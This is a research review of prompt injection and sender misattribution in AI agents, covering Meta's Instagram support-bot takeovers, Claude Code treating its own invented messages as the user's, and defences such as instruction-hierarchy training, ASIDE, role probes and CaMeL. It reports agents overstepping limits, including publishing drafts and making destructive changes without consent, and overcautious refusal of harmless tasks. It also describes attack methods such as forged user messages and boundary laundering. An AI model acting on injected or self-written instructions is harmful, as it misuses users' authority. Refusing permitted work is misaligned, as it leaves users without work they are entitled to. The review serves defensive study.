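In the Instagram case, attackers openly instructed the AI support assistant that Meta had introduced to help people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, in which the attacker requests a password reset and tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant then sends that address a code that allows the reset. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* connects the method to takeovers of several prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. That may be too high, because Meta told Nebraska that its figure for that state was an upper bound that could include legitimate resets.

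The stranger was the user of the chat, and the error was to treat that user as the account holder. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account.

If Meta's explanation is right, the incident is very close to Hardy's compiler. In both cases, a customer named something he had no right to, a file in Hardy's case and an account in Meta's, and a program used its own authority on it without checking the customer's. The support system as a whole was therefore a confused deputy. It is doubtful that the language model was the confused part, because an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the reset link. Meta has an interest in defending its AI tool, but its promise to fix the check before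 relaunching the tool is consistent with its explanation.

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, says that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection and blames the decision to let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step. This is compatible with Meta's explanation, since a bot without that power could not have exposed the bug. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the attack to the way fraudsters talk human support staff into giving them access. The comparison overstates the role of persuasion, because the attacker in the video only had to ask. The hackers said that their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, which works outside the conversation by requiring a second proof of identity at login.

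### Misattribution without an attacker

When an attack succeeds, it is unclear whether the agent misidentified the sender or was merely persuaded to comply. Cases where nobody tried to deceive the agent avoid this ambiguity, but few are on record.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a researcher asked one agent, Ash, to compare notes with another, Flux, on Discord, to see whether they would get stuck in a loop. Flux saw its own earlier posts, tagged with its own user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and after about six minutes Flux worked it out and ended the conversation. Flux had drawn the wrong conclusion even though the ID on the messages was correct and nobody had posed as Flux.

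Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported that it mistook its own text for theirs. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking it to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors. It listed them, then wrote itself a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should deploy, and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, it said that he had written the message. Young describes a similar case in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, in which Claude Code was monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, it wrote messages that it marked as coming from a human. Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, which it followed.

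Dwyer (2026) argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* that this error is distinct from hallucination and from a lack of permission boundaries. He is right that tighter permissions would only have limited the damage. The distinction from hallucination is less clear, because the agent did invent a message. But the agent then gave that message the authority of a user's request, which does not happen in ordinary hallucination.

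Neither writer's account shows where the error arose. The software normally stops a model when it generates the marker that ends its turn. If the model continues past that point, it may write what a user would plausibly say next, producing a passage with the assistant's role but a user's style. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that a model could go by style rather than role when the two conflict. But the software might instead have labeled the passage with the wrong role, and the model would then have read that label correctly.

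In another report, the software does seem to be at fault. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Bug Let Planning Tool Execute Destructive Code Changes Without Consent* describes a user's complaint about the step where Claude Code presents a plan for approval. The tool that handles this step returned an approval the user had not given, and the agent went ahead with destructive changes. An agent has good reason to trust that tool's output, so this is weak evidence of a model confusing its sources.

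These cases involved role confusion or faulty labelling, but the agent was not a confused deputy in any of them, because no outsider gained the use of anyone's authority. The record is thin. Apart from Flux, it consists of a few anecdotes about one product from users who happened to notice, with no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

People tend to write about agents that fail. Shapira and colleagues are more open than most about how this affects their evidence. They say they did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Suppose an impersonation has a 1 in 50 chance of working on each independent attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A description of one success would not show whether the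 attack works rarely or every time.

Commercial interests add to the problem, because security companies discovered most of the product flaws and many of them sell protection against such flaws. Ravia ends his account of EchoLeak by mentioning safeguards that his own laboratory had developed. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a commentary by Office 365 for IT Pros on Zenity's earlier findings, calls them sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped. Zenity had demonstrated the attack on its own replica of a well-known company's agent, which proves that the design was vulnerable but not that anyone had stolen anything from the original.

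Successful attacks can also go unnoticed and so never be published. The EchoLeak email could include an instruction that Copilot not mention it as a source, so an employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. A vendor's statement that nobody exploited a flaw is only as reliable as the vendor's ability to detect exploitation. Meta says the Instagram breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later, when instructions were already circulating on Telegram. The published cases may therefore understate how many agents have failed, even if they also exaggerate how easily an agent fails.

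Even a complete log would not show which source the model attributed a message to. Shapira and colleagues published the Discord conversations from their study in full, but these record only what people wrote to the agents and how the agents replied. The study uses words such as "believed" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. The evidence on EchoLeak has the same gap. Copilot may have treated the email as the employee's request, or it may have classified the text as an outsider's and followed it anyway. An investigator could learn more by measuring the model's hidden states during the attack, or by repeating the attack with the same words under another sender's name. For a closed product that the vendor has already patched, only the vendor can run either test.

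## Tests of ways to make models track the sender

If agents obey strangers because they misattribute the strangers' text, agents that attribute text more accurately should obey strangers less. Attempts to build such agents therefore also test this explanation. Fewer successful attacks would not be enough to confirm it, because a model can also learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack.

### Training on the instruction hierarchy

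*The Instruction Hierarchy* introduced this kind of training in 2024, using two sorts of examples. The first taught a model to follow harmless lower-ranked instructions. OpenAI's researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put them in messages of different rank. They trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. The second taught the model to ignore conflicting instructions by training it to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. For web pages, the researchers had another model write the injections and rewarded it for misleading the model being trained.

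Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests. It also rose for injections in the output of tools other than the browser, though the training data included no such injections. General ability held up, but in two tests the model more often refused harmless requests written to resemble attacks. The method also taught the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, which would stop a coding agent from following the instruction file in its own project.

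Current work relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from their scores. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A model may fail because the task is hard and not because it misjudged the ranking, exploit the errors of a model that grades it, or refuse everything. The researchers therefore chose easy tasks that a short program can grade, such as answering in valid JSON or never revealing a PIN. An attacker model without safety training writes the lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks include a harmless request that looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

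The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Success rate of human attackers across tasks | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score on difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
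| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who got bonuses for success. They averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model against the finished version. It was more persistent than the workers and did better, with a success rate that started low and kept climbing.

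Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to reason about which instruction has priority before it answers (*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*). Their 7,192 training examples concern ordinary rules. For example, a system message might ask for highlighted sections while the user asks for no special formatting. The training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the conflicts in IHEval from 46.5% to 63.5%, with little change in general knowledge or mathematics. Training with random rewards produced no gain. On safety tests, the trained model refused slightly more harmless requests.

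The largest model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 71.1% on the same conflicts when it reasoned without a reminder. It scored 91.0% when the system message told it to think about how the two messages related and which took precedence, and 92.5% after training. The reminder added no information about who had written what, so the model must already have been able to tell most of the messages apart but had been failing to apply the ranking. These conflicts contain no impostor, so they don't show that the model could recognise one.

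*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* extends hierarchy training to five levels and penalises violations according to their severity.

### Whether the training improves attribution

A model may score better after hierarchy training because it identifies senders more accurately, applies the ranking more firmly or recognizes attacks more quickly. Guo and colleagues use a grader written in advance, which must remain valid whatever the attacker does, so they let the attacker write only in the lower-ranked message. Hostile text therefore always has the lower role. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with this kind of fixed arrangement can teach a model a shortcut, such as reacting to the wording of an attack wherever it appears.

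The variety of tasks in *IH-Challenge* makes such a simple shortcut less likely, and the trained model also resisted new attacks that contained a fake system message. But a model could learn to reject fake system messages by their appearance. Putting the same text in both roles would show whether the model relies on the role or on the text's appearance. Ye and colleagues suggest another check, using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds patterns for it to recognise.

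Indirect evidence suggests that hierarchy training taught OpenAI's gpt-oss models whom to obey without making them rely on role tags to identify who is speaking. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the models upheld early operator instructions far more often than Qwen models did. But in Ye and colleagues' measurements, user-style text in tool tags still scored high for Userness.

### Marking the source on every token

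Usually, the role word appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to connect it to everything that follows. The software could instead record the source in every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. In the simplest version, called role embeddings, the model learns one vector for each role, and the software adds that vector to the embedding of every token in the role. Wu and colleagues developed a method of this kind called ISE.

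Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead of adding to it. If E(x) is the usual embedding of token x, the network receives

- E(x) when x belongs to an instruction
- R·E(x) when x belongs to data

where R takes the numbers two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This adds no weights to the model, which then needs only fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing, because the software applies it according to where the text came from.

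Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of which contained attacks. They compared ASIDE with standard models in which special tokens marked instructions and data, and a prompt explained which was which. The table gives the average attack success rate on tests with instructions hidden in data.

| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
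|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Usefulness hardly changed. ISE did little better than the standard models on any of these tests. Almost all of the average improvement in the last row came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the other four models barely changed.

Probe results suggest why rotation (ASIDE) worked better than addition (ISE). In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method. The probe's accuracy then fell to about the standard model's level in later layers with ISE, but remained the highest throughout with ASIDE.

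Zverev and colleagues also changed the source signal while keeping the words the same, which Ye and colleagues had not done. They took 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data and gave only the hidden instruction's tokens the unrotated embeddings. The model then carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often. This is the most direct evidence that how a model represents the role of a text affects whether the model obeys it. But the evidence comes from models trained to use that particular signal, which separates instructions from data, not one sender from another.

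Another limitation of ASIDE for agents is that its tests used single-turn prompts in which the software already knew which part was data. That setup suits an email client, but not a user who pastes a stranger's article into her own message. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) offers a way to mark part of a message. The software selects a passage, and small trained adapters edit that passage's hidden states at every layer, so typed text can't create or remove the mark. But someone still has to tell the software where the pasted article begins.

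*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that only an unforgeable signal of this sort can guarantee the separation of instructions from data. A token's position in the input does not identify who wrote it, and attackers can forge ordinary markers. The forgery objection is weaker for real special tokens, which outsiders cannot type. An unforgeable signal also gives the model the right information without guaranteeing that the model will act on it. ASIDE's models received such a signal for every token and still followed more than a quarter of the StruQ injections.

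### Gaps and parallel streams

Wang and colleagues proposed a related change to position encoding, which gives a transformer each token's place in the sequence. They leave gaps in the numbering between messages, so the model receives a boundary signal that nobody can produce by typing.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with a separate stream for each role. At every step, the model reads a token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. A learned vector marks which stream each token belongs to, and positions in each stream are counted from zero. Each token can attend to earlier tokens in any stream, so the model can still relate a request to a document.

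Su and colleagues used separate streams mainly to let a model read, think and act at the same time, but they also report stronger resistance to prompt injection. They attribute this to a clearer signal of which text is input and which the model wrote itself. An agent that mistakes a document for its user also needs to distinguish user messages from documents, which are both input. Separate streams could help it do so, but a single stream for all tool results would still mix one stranger's email with another's.

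Edelman and colleagues point out that published tests of role embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams did not include injections with forged special tokens. In principle, these designs should cope with such attacks, since a forged boundary inside an email would have the same source mark as the rest of the email. But a model can receive a reliable signal and not use it, as Edelman and colleagues' toy network did with real special tokens. A model with role embeddings could make the same mistake if its training never included convincing forgeries that conflicted with the embeddings.

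### Comparing the perceived role with the real one

Another approach is to detect the model's attribution errors without changing how it attributes messages. The software records every message's true role, and a linear probe can estimate from the model's hidden states which role the model perceives. If a message is recorded as "tool" but the probe indicates "user", the software can stop the agent before it acts.

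Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on artificial conversations in which every message was random tokens. The probes learned to tell tokens in tool messages from those in user and assistant messages. Random text worked best, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that it has no style or meaning to reveal the sender, so the probes must learn how message structure affects the hidden states. The conversations also contained changes of speaker, which Ye and colleagues' training passages lacked.

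They tested the probes on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, counting only attacks that had misled the model at least once in eight runs. They focused on false-positive rates between 0% and 1%, because users would soon switch off a detector that kept interrupting harmless work. On both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The probes beat detectors trained on realistic injections, some with forged markers, and detectors trained only on misleading content did worse still. The role probes were trained without any injections, so they could not have learned to recognise particular attacks.

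The 2,156 clean runs produced no false alarms, but they are too few to establish how rare false alarms would be in a busy product. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. Some harmless documents might also raise the rate. For example, a saved chat log contains real users' messages, and a model may represent them as user messages even when a tool has returned them.

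The comparison catches only role spoofing, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. The perceived and true roles match if a model recognises an email as a stranger's but obeys it anyway, or if the software attaches the wrong label, as OpenClaw did with group-chat messages. An attacker might also write text that misleads the model while keeping the probe's reading normal. Edelman and colleagues made padding useless by judging each tool message by its most suspicious token, but they do not report a test against an attacker who tunes text to evade the probe. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of that kind to break other defences that had looked strong.

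Asking the model who sent each passage was unreliable against an informed attacker, whose text could tell the model how to answer. Probes don't depend on the model's answer, and they add little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already produced.

Edelman and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes linear probes that flag injected instructions. Such a probe might recognise attacks directly, without comparing roles, and would then share the weakness of detectors trained on examples.

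### Memorised attacks or recognised senders

Ye and colleagues hold that current defences work mainly by memorising attack patterns, and that this does harm even when it succeeds. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from a forgery can defend itself only by relying less on both, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. A model that refuses uploads because they look dangerous will also refuse its user's uploads, so the model decides instead of the user.

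When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at attack rates would have chosen the resulting model. But its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

However, memorising attacks cannot explain every gain. ASIDE made models more resistant to attacks even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and Zheng and colleagues' models improved on conflicts after training on formatting rules and similar constraints. Ye and colleagues also probed only four open models, so their measurements cannot show how commercial models' defences work.

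Edelman and colleagues take a more moderate view. They accept that developers may remove the known forms of role spoofing by training on them, but call this approach brittle, because Qwen3.5-27B learned to resist one misleading cue and remained vulnerable to another. Developers report falling attack rates. However, *Semantic Overlays* cites results from the PIArena benchmark in which frontier models, including models trained specifically to resist injected instructions, followed them in 31% to 92% of cases.

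One experiment could test these positions against each other. Before and after a round of training, researchers would give a model the same harmless requests, sometimes from its real user and sometimes in a tool result that imitates the user. If the model had learned to recognise senders, it would refuse the forged requests and still obey the user. If it had memorised suspicious requests or phrases, it would either refuse both or still obey forged requests with unfamiliar wording. Researchers would also use role probes to measure the Userness of the forged text, which should fall if the model has become better at attribution.

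Checking whether the training is brittle requires a different test, one that uses a kind of forgery the training did not cover. New imitations of message markers would not be enough, because the fine-tuned Qwen model had already handled those. If a model trained on forged markers and misleading content also resisted impostors who used some third cue, Edelman and colleagues' objection would be much weaker.

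The developers' case would be strongest if attack rates stayed low against attackers who forge user messages and keep adapting, and the model still did the same things for its real user. The developers have published attack rates, but not whether the model's behavior for its real user changed. Outsiders can measure that behavior on commercial models, as AgentDojo did, but only the developers can compare those models' hidden states before and after training.

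## Tests of designs that tie authority to the source of a request

Developers can also design an agent on the assumption that its model will sometimes mistake a stranger for the user. Software around the model then limits what a piece of text can make the agent do, based on the text's source. Such a design works if an attack fails even when the model is completely fooled. It usually also blocks some things the user wants, so researchers measure both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

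### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, one of the leading designs, in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. In the inbox example, they would work as follows.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows the user the result.
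2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The mail tool returns the twelve emails, and the interpreter stores them in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.
3. The program passes the emails to a quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but cannot call any tools. This model writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, including values computed from other values. It therefore labels the summary as dependent on the emails.
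5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call's arguments and their labels against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

The forged request in the twelfth email reaches only the quarantined model. That model may well mistake the request for the user's words, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that sends a file, so the email can at most distort the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow paths in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text can still influence which of those paths the agent takes.

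The policy check matters more when the user asks for something riskier. Suppose she tells the agent to pay an invoice in her inbox. The program must then include a payment, and the amount and account number come from an email, so an attacker who sends a false invoice doesn't need to add a step to the plan. Capabilities in Hardy's sense, which are unforgeable references, don't stop such attacks, but Rajani and colleagues proved that full provenance tracking does. CaMeL's labels serve the same purpose as that tracking. Its developers call the labels "capabilities", but they are records attached to data.

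### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several specialised agents share the tools and an orchestrator assigns their tasks. Each agent ran CaMeL without security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The table gives the success rate of 949 attacks on each model and the share of 97 harmless tasks that the agents completed without an attack.

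| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most, but the number of tasks they completed also fell the most. Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

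Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to finish its plan before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already handles that result. The program must also process tool outputs that the privileged model has never read, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

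On these figures, GPT-5.5 gained nothing from CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and may be weaker than an adaptive attacker's. Edelman and colleagues' forged user messages worked on the slightly older GPT-5.4 nearly as often as real requests. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how convincing a forgery is, but researchers can't observe this by testing it with unconvincing forgeries.

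Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of adding policies to CaMeL. They ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policies, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it succeeded in 18 of 48 with either model. Among the attacked runs that finished, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 without policies and none of 588 with them.

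The policies stopped only five attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks, but most of the benchmark's attacks never test them. In 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that a plan for the user's task has no reason to include, so separating planning from reading is normally enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47, where the plan already contains what the attack requires.

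*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, in part because the program its model writes is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

### Simpler designs and the privilege rule

CaMeL is a demanding version of a more general idea. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and describe six ways to do this, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must never be able to trigger a harmful action.

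| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Have a document misclassified |
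| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, and another reads but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

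Context minimisation is meant for cases where the user is the attacker or has pasted in hostile text. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the request from the model's context, and the model writes its answer from the query's results alone.

David C recommends that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The dual-LLM pattern also makes this rule practical, because only the model that reads the emails loses its privileges, so the assistant can still send replies.

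The rule is less strict than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle when the writer has privileges of their own. If a coworker may already edit a shared calendar, an agent could read her email and still change that calendar for her, but the software would have to establish that the email came from her.

### Later designs and their costs

Provenance is easy to lose when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarising job applicants. The applicants' records contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outsider. An orchestrator obtained the records from a database agent, had them summarised, and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. Because the notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user, its privileged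 model read the attacker's instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it caused every successful attack that remained in their tests of CaMeL. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate routes for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and keeps the labels on data as it moves between agents. No attack succeeded against it on any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting the agents individually with CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

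CaMeL can also lose provenance within a single agent. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a flag to one value, then changes it only if a secret account balance is high enough. If the balance is low, the program skips the change and the flag keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the balance is low. Rajani and colleagues' full version of provenance tracking covers this kind of influence, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss it, and Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

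Garby and colleagues responded with a programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that, in this language, untrusted input cannot affect protected results, except through whether the program finishes or where the program explicitly allows it. They call this permission endorsement, as Rajani and colleagues do. The language's test agent, Randori, first runs its program in an artificial environment so it can correct mistakes without letting real untrusted text influence the plan.

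With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Removing endorsement reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 on Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 on MiMo-v2.5.

Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare in advance for many possible screens. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, their design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

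Other designs control what the agent reads and does, but not how it plans. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), an agent that handles invoices receives a reference number and a short summary in place of each full invoice. When it proposes an email, a policy engine approves that exact message for that recipient, user and session. Separate software then checks that nobody has altered the request or used the approval before, and only this software can send the email. On AgentDojo with the older GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%. With SecureClaw, the agent completed fewer tasks when nobody attacked it, but more under attack (56.6% compared with 47.2%), because fewer attacks diverted it.

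*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares two systems that check every tool call, its own APC and the earlier Progent. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, APC completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87% of office tasks, while Progent completed about 60% and 89%. The APC figures assume that a person approves some of the actions it would otherwise block.

The next table compares results for harmless tasks, including those Garby and colleagues report for TypeGuard, a related system. The tests and models differ, so the table is not a ranking of the designs.

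| Design | Test | Completed without protection | Completed with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| TypeGuard | AgentDojo, Slack tasks | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 60.8% |

Better models may reduce the drawbacks of planning in advance, since they can better anticipate what the data will contain, but they will not remove the drawbacks of the labels themselves. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied label creep, in which restrictive labels spread from value to value until the agent can do very little. In their simulations, the resulting loss of function depended strongly on how designers connected the agents and distributed the tools.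 Careful design reduced this loss but couldn't fully prevent it, so they conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels deliberately.

### Identity outside the model

A provenance label is only as reliable as the software's record of who sent the text. Software can stop an impostor like the one who copied the display name of Ash's owner by giving a message the user's label only if the sender's fixed account ID matches the user's. The model then doesn't have to judge who sent the message from a name or tone.

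The services an agent calls need similar information. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee who isn't allowed to read the personnel database asks an agent that is allowed to read it for everyone's salary. If the agent presents a token that names both itself and the employee, the database can check the employee's permissions and refuse.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) treats authenticated delegation of this kind as a separate requirement from checking what an agent does. That requirement is harder to meet when agents delegate to each other. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to summarise invoices. The agent finds a payment request in a hostile email and passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that it was only permitted to read. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would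 require a cryptographic record that traces the authority for every step back to permission granted by a person. Such a record could show the payment service that the user had authorised only a summary.

In the original inbox example, a token that names the user would not stop the theft, because the agent is acting for her and she is allowed to send her own files. A credential limited to the task would stop it, because summarising an inbox requires permission to read mail but not to send it. This protection weakens as tasks get broader. An agent that pays invoices needs a credential for payments, and the mail server or the bank can't determine from that credential alone which email prompted a particular payment.

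Permissions can also change while an agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that in long chains of delegation, withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already running, so a check at the start of the task is not enough. Shutting down a supervising agent may also leave the agents it started running.

### NIST and the Model Context Protocol

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), identity and authorisation are a key focus, including how to authenticate agents, limit their permissions and record their actions. NIST also plans to examine whether agents need new security frameworks or existing ones are enough.

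In the same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published an initial draft of a NIST concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. It poses questions about whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) put the number of formal responses at more than 600 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and next steps. The concept paper collects questions for a possible demonstration project and does not set requirements for developers.

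The Model Context Protocol (2025) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its security guidance of 25 November 2025 has a section on the "Confused Deputy Problem", but it covers login tokens and proxy servers, not models that mistake a stranger for the user. A proxy server connects agents to another company's service, such as a calendar. If a user has already approved the proxy's access to her calendar, an attacker can register a malicious program with the proxy and persuade her to click a link. The program can then gain access she never agreed to give it if the calendar service relies on her earlier approval and the proxy doesn't ask her about the new program.

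The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses the access she gave it for someone else. The attack does not require a language model. The main remedy is for the proxy to get the user's consent separately for each program, as Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* recommends. ogwilliam-blog's *MCP authentication security best practices* describes the danger as users being tricked into authorising malicious programs. Even if a developer follows this advice perfectly, the agent could still send out a file because of the twelfth email.

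Bastion also reports that token passthrough remains common even though the protocol forbids it. In token passthrough, a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. This hides which program made the request, so it undermines any attempt to trace authority back to a person.

### When the user wants the agent to obey a document

Designs that rely on provenance work best when the user says what to do and outside text supplies only information. But some users want outside text to determine what the agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with details of a different payment. Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both involving this task and attack. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer make the genuine payment either.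 Both payments come from a file the user told the agent to follow, so they have the same provenance.

Another task asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The agent never departed from its plan, so it kept control-flow integrity in the formal sense, but the plan allowed whoever wrote the file to use any of the tools.

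In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness across a range of defences. They sorted tasks by how much the user specified. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content the agent read than when the user at least named the action. They add that people usually leave details to an agent, so the benchmark's more precise tasks may make these designs look safer than they are in use.

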